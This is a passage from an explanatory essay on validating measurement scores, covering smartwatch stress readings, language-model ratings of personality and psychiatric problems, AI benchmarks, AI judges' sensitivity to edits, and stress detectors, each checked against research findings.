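Siepe and colleagues asked students four times a day how much they agreed with "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now", on a scale from 1 to 7. Each morning the students also rated how well they had slept. The researchers compared the stress answers with the Garmin watch's average stress score over the surrounding half-hour. They compared tiredness with "body battery", the watch's estimate of the wearer's remaining energy, and sleep quality with hours of sleep. After excluding students with too little data, they analysed 730 students for stress, 781 for tiredness and 709 for sleep.

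| | Standardised coefficient | Change in the watch's figure for each extra point reported | Approximate share of students with the opposite relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.26 | 20 minutes more sleep | 6% |
| Tiredness | −0.08 | 1.6 points less body battery, out of 100 | 17% |
| Stress | 0.03 | 0.5 points more stress, out of 100 | 35% |

These coefficients describe changes within a person. A standardised coefficient of 0.26 means that when a student's rating rises by one standard deviation, the watch's figure rises by 0.26 of a standard deviation. The last column is calculated from the average and spread of the students' individual coefficients, assuming, as the researchers' model does, that these are normally distributed.

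Sleep has by far the strongest relation of the three, but 0.26 is still modest. Part of the reason may be that people can sleep for nine hours and still sleep badly. A student whose reported stress rose from the bottom of the seven-point scale to the top would on average gain only three points out of 100 on the watch. The time of day mattered much more, since the watch's scores were 19 to 23 points higher at the later surveys than at the first. When Siepe and colleagues left the time of day out of the model, reported stress explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in the watch's score.

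They also matched the two measures in 15 ways, averaging over periods from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after the survey. For each point reported in the survey, the other measure always changed by an average of between 0.17 and 0.67 points, so the choice of period doesn't explain the result. The relation did not depend on students' age, gender or level of depression either.

The watch itself could be at fault. Garmin's supplier has not explained its algorithm in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. About 57 per cent of the stress scores were between 0 and 25, which Garmin counts as rest, and the distribution broke sharply at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this may be a way to avoid telling wearers too often that they are stressed. But the same model of watch did reasonably well as a measure of arousal in a laboratory. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven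 Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) tested it on 60 people and found that its stress score differed between rest and mentally stressful tasks, and correlated with measurements from a chest strap. The score only marginally predicted how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone was more strongly associated with their reports. Garmin's formula may therefore lose some of the information about felt stress that the heartbeat contains.

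The question could be at fault instead. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, the review that found little robust evidence for such questions, counted 114 smartphone measures of stress in 108 studies, and 84 of those measures were a single question. Two studies found no significant association between smartphone measures and cortisol, a stress hormone, in hair, while another found a small association with heart rate variability. Researchers who use such a question as the standard for a watch are therefore testing one measure that has had little validation against another.

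A poor question is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The students' answers about sleep and tiredness were also single questions on the same scale, and they did better. Students mostly reported low stress, with an average of 2.4 out of 7, but their stress answers varied almost as much from one survey to the next as their sleep ratings did from day to day. If the true correlation were 0.30 and the watch made no random errors, the stress question would need a reliability below 0.01 to bring the correlation down to 0.03, which would mean that almost all the variation in the answers was random error.

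The remaining explanation is that the watch and the question measure different things that are both called stress. The watch responds to arousal, which can be pleasant. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sensor-based stress measures were related to both good and bad moods, and another in which the watch's stress scores rose after a vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. This explanation fits the results best because it accounts for both the laboratory findings and the weak relation with felt stress. It could also explain why the relation differs so much between students, since some people's hearts may race mostly from worry and others' mostly from excitement or exertion.

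Siepe and colleagues did not fill in a whole matrix, so their study can't show whether the watch's stress score tracks reported tiredness better than reported stress. In a more decisive study, researchers would also ask students how excited they felt and measure arousal with a second device, such as a skin conductance sensor. If the watch measures arousal, its stress score should agree with the second device's readings and rise with both excitement and worry. Part of any correlation between the watch's own stress and body battery scores is built in, because Garmin calculates both from heart rate, heart rate variability and activity.

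### AI scores and questionnaires

AI models that read people's own words match questionnaires more closely than the watch did. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to make a recording of about a minute each day, usually for two weeks, describing the day's most significant event. Each evening the participants also completed an 81-item questionnaire. Six language models rated five kinds of psychological problem from 0 to 100 using the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the six ratings.

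Across people, the AI ratings and the questionnaire scores for the same problem correlated 0.42 on average, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61. Across days for the same person, the average correlation was 0.28. In both comparisons, the AI ratings correlated most strongly with the questionnaire scores for the same problem, unlike the stress score in the invented example. Every AI rating was also related to what clinicians had found in interviews. The evidence was weaker for antagonism and anankastia (excessive self-control), where the AI ratings and the questionnaire scores had different patterns of association with other variables.

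The diary was itself a kind of self-report, because its instructions asked people to say how they had behaved and felt. Someone who is ashamed of losing their temper may leave it out of both the diary and the questionnaire, and the two will then agree. The watch's readings don't depend on what its wearer is willing to say, so it would be unfair to conclude from this comparison that AI is better than the watch.

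Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to score psychological constructs from people's essays, online posts and other records. Across five datasets and nine constructs, its scores correlated 0.39 on average with the writers' own questionnaire results. General-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.32 to 0.35. Chiron's training included other people's questionnaire results, which may explain some of its advantage. A model can learn from these results how people with a certain writing style tend to fill in questionnaires, including how they flatter themselves. Its scores would then agree more closely with new questionnaires without measuring the construct any better.

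Chiron also did well on a version of Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. Ye and colleagues compared the correlations among Chiron's scores with published correlations for 150 pairs of constructs, such as depression and anxiety, and the two sets correlated at 0.81 to 0.82. This is encouraging, but published correlations often come from people who filled in several questionnaires in one sitting, so they may contain method variance that Chiron reproduces.

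Scores can also correlate with another measure but vary too little from person to person. On five personality traits, the frontier models' scores were only about 40 per cent as spread out as the self-reports, and Chiron's were 57 per cent as spread out. The models rate unusual people as closer to average than those people rate themselves, so a clinic that applied a questionnaire's cut-off to these scores could miss many of the people it was looking for.

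### Two AI models are not two methods

A developer might try to avoid questionnaires by showing that two AI models' scores agree. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) tested how well such agreement can replace a questionnaire. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users on five personality traits, based on two years of posts. The users had also completed a personality questionnaire.

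| Trait | Agreement between the two models | Agreement of their average with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The questionnaire had only two questions per trait and low reliability. Correcting for that raises the right-hand column to between 0.25 and 0.48, still well below the agreement between the models. Repeating the prompts would not have revealed the problem, because each model's ratings were highly reliable when averaged over ten runs. Likewise, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found high reliability across repeated runs when models rated people's personalities from interviews, but only limited agreement with a questionnaire.

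Some of the agreement between the models may reflect real features of the users that the questionnaire missed. But the models read the same posts, followed the same instructions and had probably learned from much of the same text. If both have learned that people who post party photographs are extraverted, they will make the same mistake about a shy person who photographs other people's parties. AI judges of chatbot answers share errors for similar reasons. Both models rated the users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more extraverted than the users rated themselves.

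Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. Agreement between two language models that read the same text is closer to evidence of reliability. To make methods more independent, they recommend varying the data source, the situation, the scoring procedure and the observer's role. A company could compare an AI's stress score with a colleague's observations or with a record of missed breaks.

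The matrix can also show when two models share method variance. Suppose the company with the stress and fatigue scores adds a second AI model. The two models' stress scores correlate 0.75, but the first model's stress score also correlates 0.65 with the second model's fatigue score. Most of the agreement between the models therefore comes from something that stress and fatigue scores have in common. Only the small difference between 0.75 and 0.65 supports the stress score.

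*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows how much difference the stricter requirements can make for simulated users, which are language models playing people with assigned personalities. Two methods of measuring the same facet of personality agreed better than chance in 99 per cent of 360 tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. But only 79 per cent of the tests passed the comparison with different facets measured by different methods, 71 per cent passed the one with different facets measured by the same method, and 68 per cent met all the requirements. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity had the worst results, perhaps because they are hard to tell apart in people too.

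### Comparing 56 AI benchmarks

The same questions apply to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark for "reasoning" should rank models more like other reasoning benchmarks do than like benchmarks for something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped each benchmark by the concept its makers said it measured. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the models' scores were too close together or because the results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers.

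Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A buyer who chose the least biased model on one benchmark might find it among the worst on another. Bias may not be a single quality, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. A model could describe nurses in sexist terms and still treat men's and women's loan applications alike.

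Among capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. The scores did clearly distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on avoiding refusals of harmless ones, as one would expect if some models are simply more cautious.

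Desai and colleagues also found strong signs of method variance. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested what predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Sharing a scoring format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by an AI judge and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

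When the same AI judge scores both helpfulness and honesty, the two scores could rise together because of the judge. But a difference in results between test formats may reflect a real difference between models, because picking the safe option in a multiple-choice question and refusing a harmful request in conversation may be different abilities.

The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, seems to reflect reasoning ability. BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias, so a model that reasons better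 could appear to have become fairer.

### What a general factor means

Investigators often use a *factor model* to separate the effects of constructs from those of methods. They write each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables, called factors, plus error, and find the weights that best reproduce the correlations between scores. The calculation for stress and fatigue used a simple factor model. Its six correlations were too few to determine the seven unknowns: how strongly each of the four scores reflects its construct, the true correlation between stress and fatigue, and how much each method contributes to the correlation between its two scores. A developer who plans to use such a model should measure at least three constructs with at least three methods, since three of each would give 36 correlations for at most 24 unknowns.

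More data does not necessarily show what a factor measures. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61 per cent of the systematic variation, the form of the questions for about 22 per cent, and the difference between mechanical and electrical knowledge for about 12 per cent. The general factor could have been real skill from working in industry or practice at multiple-choice tests, since both kinds of question used that format.

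Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when ordinary factor models are fitted to AI benchmark scores, the dominant factor tends to be a proxy for the size of the language model. Similarly, if children aged five to 15 took a vocabulary test and ran a race, older children would do better at both, and a factor model would find a general ability that was mostly age. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which then determine the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. This model gave a more parsimonious fit than the ordinary factor model and no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

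Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't adjust for general ability, which may partly explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike. An overseer can make a rough adjustment without a factor model by comparing only chatbots of similar size. If helpfulness and correctness scores correlate 0.9 across all chatbots but 0.3 among those of similar size, then much of the 0.9 came from larger models being better at both.

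## Testing whether the score responds to the construct

Comparing only chatbots of similar size removes one rival explanation for a correlation, but others remain. An overseer can often learn more by deliberately changing the quality and seeing how the score responds. If Borsboom is right that a score is valid when differences in the quality cause differences in the score, this experiment is the most direct test of validity.

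Suppose an AI judge gives an answer about a painkiller 8 out of 10 for helpfulness. The overseer writes two versions of the answer. One uses American spelling instead of British, and its score should stay at 8. The other gives a maximum dose ten times too high, and its score should fall. *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the score unchanged. *Sensitivity* here is the share of relevant edits that change the score, which differs slightly from its meaning in medical testing.

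In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Jianlin Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of invariance and sensitivity is possible, so an overseer cannot infer one from the other. A judge that gave every answer 8 would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and a judge that picked a new number whenever anything changed would have the reverse. Both judges are useless, yet each would average 50 per cent across the two figures. Chen and colleagues therefore report the figures side by side, and disregard sensitivity when invariance is low.

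The construct determines which changes are irrelevant. A more formal tone shouldn't affect a score for accuracy, but it should affect a score for friendliness. The size of a change is a poor guide to its relevance, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a true sentence false, while a rewritten paragraph can make the same claim as before.

### Judges that miss errors

One instrument can fail both tests, as *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found in programs that score essays. Earlier studies had shown that such programs were too stable, and the paper found that small changes to an essay could also shift its score a lot. The words that caused these shifts had usually occurred together with particular marks, so the programs had learned a coincidental link between the words and the marks.

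Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on five language models in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They altered answers in 22 ways, for example by changing a number, reversing a fact or ignoring a requested format, and people checked the altered answers. On average, the models missed the drop in quality in more than half the cases. Sometimes a model described the error correctly in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

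More recent judges also miss many errors. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, using edits written by two other models.

| Judge | Score changed after an irrelevant edit | Score fell after a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2–3% | 47–53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 63–65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 65–69% |

Gemma was the most consistent judge and detected the fewest errors. On school mathematics problems, its verdicts matched the answer key about 90 per cent of the time, but it detected only 9 or 10 per cent of the errors that Hassell and colleagues added to answers it had approved. A judge that approves nearly everything can match an answer key well if most of the answers are right.

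These percentages also depend on which model wrote the errors. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek detected 49 per cent of the errors written by one model and 68 per cent of those written by the other. The scoring rules also affect the percentages. In the audit of DeepSeek that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, a score could move by one point and still count as unchanged, while any fall counted as detecting an error. Some falls may therefore have been due to chance.

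A judge also can't respond to an error that its input doesn't reveal. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of correct and faulty records of AI agents working with electronic patient files. Some errors didn't show in the agent's final answer, so the judges needed the actual responses from the files to detect them. Reading the agent's reasoning helped little, and judges trained on medical data were not necessarily better.

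### Claims that go beyond their evidence

Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity in AI judges before, but Doddapaneni and colleagues had. Chen and colleagues took more care over whether each edit should change the verdict. Their construct was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked that the facts had stayed the same, and a third supplied the judges. Three people then read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided which, if either, claimed too much. Any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent of the pairs. A majority of them judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict should do so.

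Seven judges then graded the sentences. A judge with a finer scale changes its grade more often after every kind of edit, so comparing raw grades would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90 per cent of the irrelevant edits. At these cut-offs, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

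Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41 per cent of the time, but random variation can't account for most of its sensitivity, because its verdict changed after only 8 per cent of the irrelevant edits. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so the average may understate the sensitivity of the strongest judges now available. The study covers four domains but doesn't give separate results for them.

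The judges noticed 38 per cent of the edits that widened a claim to cover more situations, and 26 per cent of those that made a claim sound more certain about the same situations.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" becomes "all", or similar | Wider | 45% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Wider | 45% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Wider | 36% |
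| Include more people or things | Wider | 30% |
| Delete the conditions of the study | Stronger | 38% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Stronger | 24% |
| Delete a word such as "may" | Stronger | 21% |

The average difference had the same direction for all seven judges, although it was tiny for Llama. Chen and colleagues had predicted this difference because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no trace of the deletion. The results in their table fit this explanation poorly. The judges noticed deleted conditions fairly often, and they missed added intensifiers, which are plainly visible, almost as often as deleted hedges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another way of grouping the seven edits fits the results somewhat better. The abstract also claims that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the body of the paper lists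 that experiment as not yet done.

The experiment was easier to do with this construct than it would be with helpfulness, because deleting "may" nearly always makes a claim stronger, and readers can compare the sentence with the evidence beside it. It is harder to find a small edit that makes an answer less helpful to every reader.

Even with this construct, two of the five kinds of irrelevant edit failed, and both made sentences longer. At first the model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. After Chen and colleagues filtered those out, the readers still disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded both kinds of edit, so their invariance figure of 0.945 doesn't show whether the judges favour longer sentences. An overseer worried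 about length bias needs to test for it separately.

### Labels that a simple program can guess

The labels that developers use to check judges may partly explain why judges agree with people as well as they do despite missing so many relevant changes. Chen and colleagues fitted three simple programs that had no access to evidence or context. One used only the length of a text, another counted things such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of letters. They report that such programs reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in four public datasets that compare two answers, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The programs could hardly predict the ratings in a fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, which rates single answers.

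RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a bias can reverse it. It was designed to keep the better answer from being the longer one, so a program that always chooses the shorter answer is right on about 60 per cent of pairs. A judge that favours shorter answers would look better on this benchmark than it is.

The highest figure, 67 per cent, was for people's votes in MT-Bench. People may like longer answers, or longer answers may often be better, and the audit can't separate the two explanations. Strings of letters also carry some information about content, so the output of a program that uses them may partly reflect the construct. But if an AI judge matches 85 per cent of such votes, its developer should compare that with 67 per cent rather than 50. Fitting a simple program takes little work, so an overseer can reasonably ask to see its result alongside the judge's.

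RM-Bench did best, at 55 per cent. It includes each pair of answers in three levels of style, so the better answer has no consistent style. With other datasets, an investigator can do the same afterwards by making sure that a suspected shortcut is equally common among the better and worse answers.

### Matching on heart rate

A hypothetical stress detector reads only heart rate and reports stress whenever the rate is high. A developer tests it on 100 stressed and 100 calm periods. Heart rate is high in 80 of the stressed periods and 20 of the calm ones, so the detector is right about 160 of the 200 periods, or 80 per cent.

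To find out whether it detects anything besides heart rate, the developer keeps equal numbers of stressed and calm periods at each level.

| | Stressed periods | Calm periods | Kept after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| High heart rate | 80 | 20 | 20 stressed and 20 calm |
| Low heart rate | 20 | 80 | 20 stressed and 20 calm |

The detector still reports stress in all 40 periods with a high heart rate, and is right in 20 of them. It is also right in 20 of the 40 periods with a low heart rate, so its accuracy is now 50 per cent, no better than chance. A detector that used some other sign of stress would have kept part of its advantage over chance.

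Matching can be too strict. If stress caused the high heart rate in most of those 80 periods, the detector was responding indirectly to stress, and matching discarded most of that evidence. The 50 per cent result means the detector provides no information about stress beyond heart rate, so it will fail when something other than stress, such as lifting a patient, raises the heart rate.

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, applied this method to three public datasets, all recorded with the Empatica E4, a research wristband. It measures heartbeats, movement, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises briefly when people sweat. The first dataset, WESAD, has 15 people who took a confrontational laboratory stress test, and its calm periods came from rest and meditation. The second, Stress-Predict, has 35 people who did a colour-naming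 task and a milder interview. The third has 15 hospital nurses recorded at work.

They divided the recordings into 64-second windows and measured *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen stressed window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the first test, they trained models on two datasets and tested them on the third. In the second, they tested models on new people from the same dataset, before and after matching each person's windows by heart rate to within five beats per minute.

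| Dataset | Simple model trained on the other two | Same dataset, before matching | Same dataset, after matching | After matching, skin signals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Stress-Predict | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Nurses | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Discrimination on WESAD barely fell after matching, so heart rate alone doesn't explain it. But the models that scored about 0.90 there scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on the other two datasets. More complicated models didn't help. On WESAD, counting the brief rises in skin conductance, which requires no training, worked as well as machine learning, and the weak results remained weak after trying four methods for adapting a model to new data. The Garmin watch in the earlier study of nurses calculates its score from heartbeats, so it lacks skin conductance, the signal that worked best here.

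For the nurses, matching removed most of the models' slight ability to tell stressed windows from calm ones. Kwon and colleagues caution against blaming heart rate for this, because the signal was too weak to begin with. One model flagged 58 per cent of the nurses' stressed windows but also 54 per cent of the calm ones, so a ward manager who acted on its alerts would do hardly better than one who picked nurses at random.

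The strong result on WESAD came partly from the models learning what the experimenters asked people to do. People stood up and talked in the stress test, so they moved more than when they were calm. Movement alone gave a discrimination of 0.83. It doesn't explain the whole result, since discrimination was still 0.86 when Kwon and colleagues compared windows with similar amounts of movement. But in the 102 windows with the most movement, discrimination fell to about 0.5. Giving the models information about movement improved their results within each dataset but mostly made them worse on the others.

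The nurses' labels may also be at fault. A program first picked out possible stress events, and the nurses confirmed or rejected them in a survey at the end of the shift. They could also add events the program had missed, but nobody did. One label could cover several hours of nursing, including quiet moments, and about 80 per cent of the windows had a stress label. The results are also imprecise because the study had only 15 nurses. Kwon and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the study whether the body's signals fail to carry over to hospital work or the labels are too sparse to show that they do. Either explanation is a reason for a hospital to wait before buying such a system. The next step for researchers is to ask nurses how stressed they are much closer to the event.

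### Comparing groups and causing stress

Investigators can also test a score on groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test gained support because patients with an anxiety state had the highest average. A developer could similarly compare the watch scores of emergency nurses and office clerks. If the nurses' scores were no higher, the developer would need to re-examine either the score or the belief that emergency nursing is more stressful. Higher scores would be less conclusive, because emergency nurses also stand more, work more nights and perhaps drink more coffee.

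An experimenter can avoid these differences by causing stress in people who are otherwise alike, or in the same people at different times. A common way to do this is the Trier Social Stress Test, the task used in WESAD. Participants prepare for three minutes, then give a five-minute speech in a mock job interview and do five minutes of mental arithmetic, in front of an audience and a camera. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) explains that the threat of being judged by others often raises cortisol.

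Device makers could use such tests far more often. In *A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks*, Sikora, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that laboratory studies of wearables often concentrate on posture and exercise and include no mental stressor. The Trier test needs several rooms and three trained judges for each session. Sikora and colleagues think virtual reality could make stress tests cheaper and more lifelike, though headsets make some people sick, which changes the signals under study. They also accept that one laboratory session can't recreate the variety of stress in daily life.

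### Did the manipulation change the right thing?

All these experiments work only if the investigator really changed the construct, and an edit can fail to do so even in a short text. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Five other workers read each review, and in 89 of the edited reviews that the study examined, the majority found that the opinion had not changed. A judge that kept the same verdict on those reviews would have been right, but a test that didn't check the edits would have counted it as insensitive. Screening the edits with AI judges removed 84 per cent of these failures but also rejected half of the edits that had worked.

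In experiments on people, researchers use a *manipulation check*, a separate measure of whether the treatment produced the intended state. In *Acute and delayed effects of THC on memories of stress*, participants reported more distress after the Trier test than after a control task, and had faster heartbeats and more cortisol. However, *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites an analysis of 348 manipulations in social psychology in which only a third had a check, and it was often a single question.

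The checks may give conflicting results. The review *Coping with Stress in Athletes* reports that the Trier test reliably produces both bodily and psychological stress, but that only about a quarter of studies found a significant correlation between people's cortisol response and how stressed they felt. Both measures rise on average, but the people whose cortisol rises most don't necessarily feel the worst. Reported distress also needs validation, so the problem of coordination applies to it too, although agreement between several different checks makes the problem less serious.

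A manipulation check can also succeed when the explanation for the scores is wrong. Suppose giving a speech makes people distressed and also makes them stand up. If their watch scores rise, the distress ratings confirm that they were distressed, but not that distress raised the scores. For this reason, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* that checks can't rule out alternative explanations and are mainly useful in pilot studies. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes a stricter check, which also tests whether other mental states stayed the same. That would help separate distress from excitement, but it wouldn't detect the effect of standing.

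A better control task is the placebo version of the Trier test, used in *Peripheral Blood Leukocyte Subpopulation Changes in Reaction to an Acute Psychosocial Stressor*. Participants stand for a speech and arithmetic, as in the stress test, but they talk about a pleasant experience, the sums are easy, and there is no audience or camera. Matching posture matters for the Garmin watch because *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* warns that posture may affect its scores even when the wearer keeps still.

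A developer could add a third task that is exciting but pleasant, such as a video game played standing up. A stress score should be higher in the real Trier test than in either of the other tasks, whereas an arousal score should also be high in the game. If the watch gave similar scores for the game and the Trier test, the developer would have to stop calling the number stress.

For helpfulness, the equivalent check is whether an edit makes the answer less useful to its readers. A pharmacist might spot the false dosage and ignore it, while a patient might take that dose. This check requires people who try to use the answers, because comparing the two versions side by side shows only which one looks worse to readers.

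## Judging the score by outcomes and consequences

To decide whether to act on the scores, a hospital that has tested its watches on speeches and video games still has to find out what happens afterwards to its nurses and patients. It has to check separately whether nurses with high scores go on to make more drug errors, whether the score improves on what a manager could predict from the rota, and whether wards make fewer errors when managers use it.

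### Prediction, added prediction and better decisions

To find out whether the score predicts errors, the hospital can record scores for a few months, hide them from everyone, and compare them with the errors that follow. Suppose nurses make an error on 6 per cent of high-score shifts and 3 per cent of low-score shifts, so the score does predict errors. Suppose also that they make an error on 8 per cent of night shifts and 2 per cent of day shifts, whatever their score, and that two thirds of high-score shifts are at night, compared with one sixth of low-score shifts. The whole difference then comes from night work, and a manager who has the rota can't predict errors any better by using the watches.

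Psychologists call the improvement a score makes to predictions from existing information its *incremental validity*. To measure it, an investigator builds one model from the existing information and another from the same information plus the score, then compares how accurately they predict outcomes for people whose data were not used to build either model. The result depends on what counts as existing information. For example, a stress score might improve predictions based on a nurse's rota but not those based on asking the nurse about their stress.

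| Question | Study | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score predict the outcome? | Score people, hide the scores and record what happens | Whether simpler information predicts it as well |
| Does the score add anything? | Compare predictions with and without it, in new people | Whether anyone can do something useful with a better prediction |
| Does using the score help? | Pick wards at random to receive the scores, and compare outcomes on all wards | Why it helped |

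Developers usually stop at the first row. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that systems with good accuracy on their training data sometimes fail to improve health, education or justice for the people they score. A system may also be less accurate at a new site. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. It therefore caught 33 per cent of cases, less than twice the roughly 18 per cent that the same number of random alerts would have caught.

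Liu and colleagues also describe studies of what happens when people use such systems. In one, researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so nobody benefited from the suggestions, however good they may have been. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. This is good evidence for the advising programme as a whole, though it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

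The effect of a score is harder to measure when the score is introduced everywhere at once. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 per cent after the state adopted a risk assessment in 2017. But prosecutors were changing their practices in the same period, and the effect of such reforms is hard to separate from that of the assessment. The right comparison is with what judges would have done without the score, which is rarely the same as what they did five years earlier.

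### Personality from a photograph

A score can predict many outcomes even when it is unclear what the score measures. For example, in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates to score five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They report that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict a graduate's business school rank, pay, job changes and career advancement.

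The scores come from an algorithm that another group published in 2020 and trained on people's photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire. In that group's tests, the photo scores correlated 0.14 to 0.36 with the questionnaire, so the two shared between 2 and 13 per cent of their variation. The full draft, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), applies the algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of 70,593 men and 26,316 women. The researchers first estimated how pay varied with each trait, then used those estimates to predict each graduate's pay from the five traits alone. Finally, they compared the top and bottom fifths of graduates by predicted pay. A "desirable" personality therefore means a combination of scores that goes with higher pay in these data.

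| Difference between the top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay after the MBA, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also allowing for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photograph and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also allowing for occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Growth in pay over five years, allowing for everything except occupation | 2.2% | 2.4% |

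The controls remove about half of the first difference for men and more than half for women, but the remainder is still noticeable. With the same controls, the pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation in graduates' careers remains unexplained.

They also tested whether the photo scores had incremental validity, meaning that they predicted pay beyond what grades and admission tests did. For this they used the records of 1,374 students at several leading business schools. The photo scores were only weakly related to grades and test results, with correlations averaging 0.06 in absolute value for men and 0.09 for women. Controlling for grades and test results hardly changed the relation between photo scores and pay. The pay difference between the top and bottom fifths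 of this group was 22 per cent for men and about 16 per cent for women, far more than in the full sample. These two figures deserve little weight because the researchers used the same students to work out which traits were desirable and to measure the difference. In a group this small, that method would produce a gap even from five random numbers per student.

The pay figures are estimates too. The data company Revelio Labs doesn't see anyone's contract, so it estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study can't show whether one of two colleagues with the same title and experience negotiated a better salary. It mostly shows which jobs people got, and employers usually meet candidates before hiring them.

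### Employers also react to faces

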